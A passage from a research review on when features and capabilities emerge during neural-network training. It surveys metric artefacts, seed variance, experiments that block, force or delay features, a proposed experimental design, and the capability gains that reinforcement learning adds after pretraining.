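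Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. They rescored the models' existing answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

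They also examined claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% came from two all-or-nothing scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that counts only whether the correct option ranks first. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had seemed to make on the multiple-choice score disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probability given to the correct option.

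The *p*¹⁰ calculation assumes that errors are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is untrue, but the results still had the predicted shape. A more important limitation is that a jump under one measure can matter even if another measure improves smoothly. A telephone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so exact match may be the right test of when a model becomes useful, even though it is a bad test of when the model began to learn. The argument also doesn't cover the plateaus in sparse parity or binary addition, where the loss itself stays flat and then falls.

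### Recognising the format or knowing the answer

A smooth rise in the probability of the correct answer also needs interpreting, particularly in multiple-choice tests, because the model may have learned only the format. Suppose a model that knows nothing about history has to answer a history question with A, B, C or D. At first it doesn't recognise the format and gives the correct letter a probability of 0.001. Later it learns that a single letter should follow and gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. Its loss on the correct letter falls from 6.9 to 1.4 without it learning any history.

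Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed this effect on MMLU in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its readout with random weights, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't produce valid answer letters. At 10%, one group still scored close to zero and another scored 25% or more. Learning the format is enough to raise accuracy from nearly zero to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

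Researchers can remove much of this effect by comparing only the probabilities of the four letters. In the history example, the correct letter's share is then 0.25 both before and after the model learns the format. But this correction doesn't help with the opposite problem, when a model can work out the answer but can't express it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that a model has to work out which answer is correct and then connect it to its letter, a step called symbol binding. A model that can do only the first part may score at chance. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that a wrong choice can come from misunderstanding the question, the format or both.

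The format objection applies less to the arithmetic results, because the GPT-3 models had to write out the digits. But a model could still get somewhat fewer tokens wrong by learning how long the answer should be. A continuous score can show that something improved before accuracy did, but researchers need further tests to find out what improved.

### The same capability in different runs

Most findings about when features and capabilities emerge come from a single training run. A second run with the same data, model size and settings starts from different random weights and often uses the data in a different order. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

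Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule had not created them.

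A graph with one run per size can therefore show a jump at almost any size. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes, and a developer trains one model of each. The capability first appears at the smallest size with probability 20%, at the second with 32%, at the third with 29% and at the largest with 15%. In the remaining 4% of cases it doesn't appear at all. Using the same seed for every size doesn't help, since one seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

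Some size thresholds are nevertheless real. In the addition experiment, one-layer models failed at every width, and successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage. Reaching the minimum size makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it in any single run.

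In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in when capabilities appear during training. They used ten Pythia runs with different initial weights at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct on tasks such as completing a repeated sequence of numbers. Runs of the same size acquired this ability at widely different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

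The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump did not come from counting only top predictions. The jump coincided with a change in attention. In the repetition task, for example, a previous-token head and a copying head formed. When the researchers gave the earlier checkpoint the later one's attention patterns in 16 heads, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. It therefore already had many of the parts the task required and mainly lacked the attention patterns to use them.

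These experiments probably overstate how much the timing of a broad capability varies, because each test used a single example. Within one run, different examples of the same task became solvable at different steps, and an average over many examples would change more gradually. Pythia's checkpoints are also up to two billion tokens apart, so a rise that looks sudden could have taken that long. The tasks were elementary, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

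Timing may also vary less for some mechanisms than for others. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads closely predicted their onset across many training settings, which would be unlikely if onset varied greatly between runs. For a capability whose timing does vary, the useful figure is the share of runs that have it by a given step. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If none has the capability by step 10,000, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Repeating a run ten times is practical for small models but rarely for the largest, so the timing reported for those models usually comes from one run, with no direct measure of how much it would vary.

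## Experiments that change training to test when features matter

Suppose feature A appears at step 1,000 in every run of a model, and capability B at step 5,000. The network may build B out of A, both may depend on something else, or B may come later only because it helps on rarer text. Checkpoints show the same sequence in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to retrain the model with A missing, delayed or supplied in advance, and see what happens to B.

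Removing a feature from a finished network tests only whether the network uses it now. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that a network may come to depend on a feature it could have learned to do without, so removing the feature causes damage that a network trained without it would not suffer. The result also depends on the checkpoint. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses one of the tasks that Ge and colleagues studied, naming the recipient of a gift. An early checkpoint of a 160-million-parameter model tended to repeat the giver's name. Disrupting the activations at the second mention of that name improved the early checkpoint's answers but made the finished model's answers worse.

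### Blocking a feature

BERT, an older kind of language model, fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads link words that are grammatically related. In "She posted a long letter", one head might link "long" to "letter" and another "letter" to "posted". When Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch, this syntactic attention formed abruptly around step 20,000, at the start of a steep fall in the loss. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model scores grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones, began to climb soon afterwards. But among 25 finished BERT models trained from different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

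To find out whether grammar needed this attention, the researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, a negative λ rewards it, and λ = 0 restores ordinary training. They trained three seeds for each treatment:

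| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar accuracy, step 100,000 | Grammar accuracy, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention raised the loss and held grammar accuracy to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, nearly matched those of models trained without the penalty by step 300,000 (0.73 against 0.74). Because the penalty stayed on throughout training, the result shows that the models needed syntactic attention at some point, but not whether they needed it early. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to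 nearby words in general, which could account for part of the worse results.

Suppressing syntactic attention for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at step 100,000, but the advantage was gone by step 300,000. This suppression ended long before syntactic attention normally forms. Chen and colleagues think it helped by letting the model learn a competing strategy, which relies on more distant words and first affects the loss at about step 6,000. Longer suppression was harder to undo. Models did worst on every measure when suppression ended while the competing strategy was forming. When it ended later, the damage was smaller, but syntactic attention never rose sharply.

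A gentler way to block a feature is to stop rewarding it during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this to test the claim that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the loss every token that completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the text. If a text contains "Ms Okonkwo" twice, the second "Okonkwo" is left out. They trained a billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of which didn't count towards the loss, and compared it with a model trained with the usual loss.

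At step 5,000, the ordinary model was 93.7% accurate at continuing a repeated random sequence, and the HAPAX model was 13.3% accurate. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens the method left out. The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than copy, such as continuing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. In some of these tasks, the right answer appears among the worked examples. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%. Both models began to improve on this stricter test at about the same time.

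The experiment also explains why in-context learning had seemed to appear suddenly. A common measure of it is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This measure jumped in the ordinary model when induction heads formed. On tokens that copying can't predict, it didn't jump in either model, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

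This is good evidence that a model can learn tasks from examples without first suddenly forming induction heads. But the HAPAX model could still copy to some extent, and the main comparison used one seed for each method, so the result doesn't show that copying is irrelevant. Language models also seem to form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. They copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15.

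### Forcing a feature

The opposite experiment gives a network part of a mechanism from the start. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two attention layers. Each input was two pictures, each followed by its label, and then a new picture from one of the same two classes. The labels were assigned at random for every sequence, so the network had to find the matching picture and copy its label. In ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while the network guessed between the two labels in the input, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

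The researchers call their method clamping. At every training step they replace the output of one part of the network with what that part would produce if it already worked perfectly, and let gradient descent train the rest. A small calculation shows why this should help. Suppose a network must make the product abc equal 1, and all three weights start at 0.1. On the squared error ½(1 − abc)², the push on a is

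bc(1 − abc)

which is about 0.01. With c clamped at 1, it is 0.099. With b and c both clamped at 1, it is 0.9. Two or three unlearned parts therefore give the familiar plateau and drop, while a single one gives a smooth fall from the start.

Singh and colleagues applied this to an induction circuit with a single induction head:

| What they supplied | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
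| Attention to the previous position | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token computation | Drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Everything needed to find the matching picture | Smooth fall |
| The previous-token computation and copying | Nearly smooth fall |

The paper concludes that three parts of the induction circuit have to develop together: passing information forward from the previous token, matching it, and copying the result. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the matching, and increasing the number of labels slowed the copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Supplying a prerequisite early therefore speeds up learning only to the extent that its absence was holding the network back. For example, an induction head needs the correct attention pattern in the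 first layer, but providing that pattern alone made little difference.

In the same study, any one of the second layer's eight heads could learn the task when the researchers disabled the other seven throughout training, though more slowly than all eight together. The head that normally formed first learned faster than the others but was not essential. All of these results come from tiny networks trained on one task, where no other features compete for the same weights.

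Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, encouraged induction heads in language models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters by adding text that rewards copying. Each addition was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting one before a natural sequence fell steadily from 50% to zero over the run. If natural sequences are at their full length of 1,024 tokens, only about 1% of the text is artificial, and most of it appears early in training.

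The additions increased the activity of induction heads but didn't reliably improve learning from examples. At a billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3 on 14 standard tests and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2. On simpler tasks designed to test learning from examples, the natural-text model did best. Removing the strongest 2% of induction heads from each layer also hurt the natural-text models most, so the extra heads in the others were largely redundant. The researchers measured the heads only at the end of training, so they can't say whether the additions made the heads form sooner.

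### Damaging the data for a period

Kittens that can't see properly out of one eye for a few weeks early in life may never see well out of it, while the same deprivation later does little harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for a similar effect in networks that recognise objects in 32 by 32 pixel photographs. They blurred the photographs by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained each network on the blurred images for a chosen number of passes, then on the sharp ones for another 160, so every network had the same time to recover.

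Networks that trained on blurred images for more than the first 40 to 60 passes never fully recovered, and in the worst case made three times as many errors. Another experiment isolated the effect of timing better than most of the language-model experiments do, because the blur always lasted 40 passes and only its starting point changed. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, in the middle of the period of fastest learning, and little or none when it began much later.

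Networks that began with other kinds of damaged data, such as upside-down images or scrambled labels, soon caught up. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. The researchers suggest that the network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred images to ignore fine detail. The main problem was therefore that the network had learned features that interfered with later training, rather than that it had lost time.

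To see where this happened, Achille and colleagues estimated how strongly the network's output depended on its weights, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

F = average of | slope of ln p(y | x) |²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, and the slope is taken with respect to all the weights. F rose steeply early in training and then fell, and networks were most easily damaged when it was high. In networks trained on sharp images, the middle layers mattered most. Blurred images shifted importance to a layer near the output. If the images became sharp soon enough, the middle layers became most important again, but after the early period the layers' relative importance hardly changed.

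Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate, with the Adam optimiser and in several network architectures, and they were more severe in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces much of this behaviour in linear networks and connects it to competition between sources of information. In these networks, the behaviour depends on depth and the structure of the data.

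The evidence from language is much weaker. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on one language and then another. They found no critical period like the one in human learners unless, partway through training, they added a penalty that made the network less able to change. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found that speech models tended to distinguish the sounds of a second language better when exposure to it began later. However, *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models keep traces of an early language long after exposure to it ends, and that these traces can help later learning.

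Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report the opposite for text models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some models trained on English for the first half of training, while others trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that began with English reached a lower final English loss.

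That comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The billion-parameter model that began with English received 75,250 updates on English in total, and the others received 32,250. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, but the whole run covered only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, and a byte is roughly one letter. With so little text, more English would probably have helped at any point in training. Their remedy has the same problem. It replaces 30% of all updates with updates on English text from the start, which lowered the English loss but also increased the number of English updates by half.

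Their experiments on image networks are more convincing, because those networks trained until their performance settled. The networks first learned random labels for 30,000 updates and then trained for 120,000 more, mostly on the correct ones. Small networks never reached the accuracy of equally small networks that had begun with the correct labels, but in wide networks the gap nearly vanished. If the same is true of language models, early mistakes would matter less as models grow, and part of the advantage of size would be that a poor start does less lasting harm. The language experiments don't show this trend, though the researchers increased the data along with model size, which may have hidden it.

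### Branching from a checkpoint

A branching experiment measures how much of a run's outcome is already settled at a given moment. Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a "parent" network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same images in different random orders. They then checked whether the finished "children" had reached the same region of low error. For two children with weights w₁ and w₂, they tested the networks in between,

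w(α) = (1 − α) w₁ + α w₂, for α from 0 to 1

The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error at its ends. If two children each have an error rate of 8% and the error peaks at 60% halfway between them, the barrier is 52 points and they are in different regions. A barrier near zero means that the two children are in the same region.

When 20-layer networks were trained on small photographs, copies that split off at the very start ended up in different regions, while copies that split off after two or three passes through the data ended up in the same one. Two or three passes are the first 1% to 1.5% of a 200-pass run. Which solution a network ends up near therefore depends on chance events very early in training, including the order of the images.

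Feature learning remained useful in these networks long after the region was fixed. Children in the same region still classified some images differently, and the later they split off, the more they agreed. Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally up to some point and then switched to a linear approximation, which can recombine the features a network has but can't form new ones. Three or four passes of normal training cut the final error to a third of what the approximation achieved from random weights. To match a fully trained network, though, normal training had to continue for 15% to 45% of the run.

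Branching also tests how sensitive training is to random variation, not to missing features. Two children could share a region because both kept a feature that they could easily have relearned. A language model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so two or three passes through a small set of photographs don't correspond to any obvious point in its run. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) uses the finding that networks split off late enough can be averaged to justify merging fine-tuned language models, but fine-tuning begins after pretraining.

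### Moving data in time

Instead of damaging data, researchers can change when a model sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, start from a way of predicting the effect. They make many small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint and record the loss on two examples each time:

influence of i on j = − covariance(loss on i, loss on j)

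If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the result is negative, and more training on example i should reduce the loss on example j. If the result is positive, more training on example i should increase the loss on example j.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a two-layer linear network, like that of Saxe and colleagues, that learned about eight living things. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it once it had to separate mammals from birds. To test whether "dog" caused these effects, they retrained the network with "dog" missing for 100 passes at different points in training. Its absence did the most harm to learning about cats around pass 3,000 and the most good around pass 6,000. They added up the differences only while "dog" was missing, so the experiment shows that an example's immediate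 effect can reverse, but not that missing an example leaves a permanent gap.

One experiment trained a language model of three million parameters and gave tokens that copying can predict four times their usual weight, for 500 steps at a time. All the runs used the same initialization and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. With it at steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500, they formed as early as step 5,000. Adding it at steps 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference, and adding it earlier delayed the heads or kept them from becoming stable. The model evidently had to reach a certain stage before it could use the extra signal.

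This experiment comes close to testing directly when data matters, but it used one set of initial weights and had no control in which other tokens counted more. Any early disturbance might have changed when the induction heads formed, because the timing of other capabilities varies a lot between seeds. The experiment tracked the strength of the induction heads, so it is also unclear whether the delay raised the loss permanently.

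Experiments with ordinary training data ask the more practical question of whether to place useful material early or late. Their answers differ:

| Source | Data moved | Which timing worked best |
|---|---|---|
| *Midtraining Bridges* | Code, in models of 70 and 160 million parameters | Early, if code is a large share of the data |
| *Lasting Effects* | Abstract artificial tasks | Before language pretraining |
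| *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | Text from a specialised field | Mixed into pretraining, not saved for later |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions* | Safety training | After 20% or 60% of pretraining, or from the start, depending on how the model generates text |

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the share of code in midtraining and when midtraining began, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pretraining. An 80% share gave the best results on code when it began early, but a large share did harm when it began late. A larger share also didn't make up for a late start, as 30% code from 84 billion tokens onwards was worse than 10% from 42 billion.

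*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) inserted artificial tasks before, during or after pretraining on language and then fine-tuned each model to answer questions. The tasks helped most when they came first, less when they interrupted pretraining, and not at all on average when they came last. Repeating them at several points gave mixed results. The gain from early tasks remained after further training on ordinary text, which makes this one of the clearer signs of an early advantage in language models.

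*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models learned a specialised field better, and forgot less general knowledge, when pretraining already included text from that field. It also cites evidence that reasoning examples help more when included in pretraining than when used only in fine-tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) extends this comparison through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But pretraining can span trillions of tokens, and these results provide little evidence about whether its first tenth matters more than its last.

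*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time to start safety interventions depended on how the model was used afterwards, so no single time was best. Under ordinary text generation, models were safest if they first learned from general harmless text for 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a search method that steers the model towards safe continuations, starting the interventions immediately was best.

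Models may also draw on different text at different stages of training even when nobody changes the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates that scientific and hard-to-predict text contributes more between steps 10,000 and 100,000 than between steps 1,000 and 10,000. These estimates come from ordinary training runs, so they can't show what would happen if the scientific text came first.

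### A decisive test

None of these experiments combines equal windows, several model sizes, enough seeds and a measure of lasting harm. A test that did could use the same design for several features. Copying is a good first choice, because researchers can identify the tokens it helps predict. Repeating the test with grammar and a specialised subject such as medicine would show whether the result applies more widely.

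1. Train ordinary language models of at least three sizes, with about ten seeds each, saving frequent checkpoints. Keep the learning rate constant after its initial rise, so that early and late windows don't differ in how fast the weights can change.
2. Choose an early, a middle and a late window. Branch from the ordinary run just before each one, and block the feature by removing its supporting data or leaving the relevant tokens out of the loss. Remove the same number of relevant tokens each time.
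3. For every blocked run, train a control that loses the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same window.
4. After the window, return the missing data at the same rate in every branch and continue for the same number of steps. Then lower the learning rate in an identical short final stage, and compare each run with a control of the same total length.
5. Measure the final loss, the features and capabilities that normally form later, and the recovery time.

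The recovery time needs a definition that doesn't favour either end of training. One possibility is

delay = steps the blocked run needs to reach a given loss − steps its control needs

If a feature is missing for a window of 5,000 steps and the model reaches a given loss at most 5,000 steps late, it has lost no more than the length of the window. A delay of 20,000 steps would mean that the missing feature also held back other learning, and a run that never caught up would be permanently harmed. The effect on a later feature can be calculated the same way, using the step at which that feature appears instead of the step at which the model reaches a given loss.

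Ten seeds should be enough to find effects of moderate size. Chen and colleagues' three seeds gave a standard error of about 0.01 in the loss, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.017 between runs. With ten runs in each group, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.008, so a lasting gap of 0.02 would be detectable. Researchers should repeat the test with windows of equal length on a logarithmic scale, such as steps 1,000 to 2,000 and 20,000 to 40,000, because the result could otherwise depend on the choice of time scale.

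If features matter most early in training, blocking them early should raise the final loss or prevent later features from forming, while models should recover from the same blocking done later. If the harm from early blocking shrinks steadily as models grow, early importance would be mainly a problem for small models. If features matter most late in training, models should recover from early blocking but not from late blocking, even with equal time to recover. If blocking in any window delays training by about the length of that window, or if the most harmful window differs between features, neither general claim is right, and the question has to be settled separately for each feature.

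## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

Every emergence date given so far falls within pretraining. If language models now gain their most important abilities in later training, even the last pretraining checkpoint is too early to show them.

### How rewards change a model

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses problems whose solutions a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it samples each token from its own probabilities. Each attempt usually earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training method then subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem, and makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

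If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The strength of the signal therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose the model chooses between a good method and a bad one, and picks the good one with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where training adjusts z. The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). In pretraining, a text that demonstrates the good method trains the model to increase ln p instead, whose slope is 1 − p. When p is 0.001, the gradient from that text is a thousand times as large as the average gradient from an attempt in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow to teach something the model rarely does, but progress speeds up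 as successes become more common.

The gains from reinforcement learning don't appear in pretraining loss because developers measure that loss before this stage. Measuring it again afterwards wouldn't necessarily show them, since reinforcement learning rewards success rather than resemblance to human text. If people who publish solutions write out a check of their result 2% of the time, for example, a model minimizes its average loss on this choice, at 0.10, by giving a check a probability of 2%. If reinforcement learning raises that probability to 90%, the model will probably solve more problems, but its average loss on the choice will rise to 2.26.

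### Equal loss, unequal capability

Pachocki argues that the various methods in modern AI mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. His post also states that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before answering, doesn't reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His reply to Pachocki compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

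| Model | Pretraining loss | Equally likely tokens | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

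Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but comparing the two models doesn't isolate its effect. At o3's launch, OpenAI (2025) reported increasing both the computation for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten, with clear gains. A model that reasons for longer can score higher without having learned more. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools. With a Python interpreter, o3 solved 98.4% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition on its first attempt, though OpenAI warns against comparing this score with those of models that had no tools.

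Ivanov gives a broader estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then used linear regression to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from that perplexity and the release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that rate remained at fixed pretraining loss. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

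The release date in Ivanov's formula stands for everything that improved over those 18 months, including longer reasoning and better example answers, so the half isn't all due to reinforcement learning. He is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

At OpenAI, later training seems to have contributed more for a time. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Then in 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall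 about seven times as fast, by Cotra and Denain's estimate. The models that solved long-open mathematical problems had both a better pretrained base and later training, so nobody can attribute those results to one stage from the loss curve.

Pretraining still produces almost everything that matters for average loss on text, but a large part of what matters for what the model enables people to do has recently come from later training. A large part of what makes models harmful has also recently come from later training. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan writes that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of unintended AI behavior.

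### Drawing out abilities or building them

A gain of 22 points at equal loss could mean that o3 had new abilities, or that it reliably used abilities GPT-4o's pretraining had already given it. Researchers try to separate these by allowing the model many attempts. The score pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sample N attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

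pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easier one in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 0.5%. After training, it solves them in 90% and 0.05%:

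| Attempts allowed | Before: easier | Before: harder | Before: average | After: easier | After: harder | After: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 90% | 0.05% | 45% |
| 16 | 81% | 8% | 45% | 100% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 100% | 12% | 56% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it almost never uses an approach that occasionally solved the harder problem.

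Yue and colleagues found this crossover in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them when allowed many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

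*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, reports the same crossover on competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, an eight-billion-parameter model did better than the starting model with 16 attempts but worse with 256. The starting model had already been through two other stages of post-training, so this comparison can't show what pretraining alone provided.

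*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports the same position with a different design. It pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, which made it possible to trace each model's outputs to their source. Reinforcement learning made the models converge on one style of solution already present in the pretraining data.

*ProRL* (2025), by contrast, argues that most such experiments stop too soon. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests coverage stagnated or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also learned from the written reasoning of a much larger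 model, which may have supplied some of the skills behind these gains.

When a model solves natural problems after reinforcement learning, it may have seen similar ones in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) avoids this problem by using invented functions that transform strings of letters and have meaningless names. A model first learned what each function does. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to combine more than two, which it had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions. The model therefore acquired a general way of combining functions it already knew.

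Much of the disagreement is about whether a new combination of existing skills counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem in one attempt out of 100,000, so it has only a 0.3% chance of finding a solution in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 59% of attempts. The pretrained model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

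This also explains why the choice of training problems matters. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled the data small models saw at every stage of training. Reinforcement learning increased the range of problems the models could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach. Training on problems that are too easy adds nothing, and if the problems are too hard, the model never solves one and so has no successes to reward.

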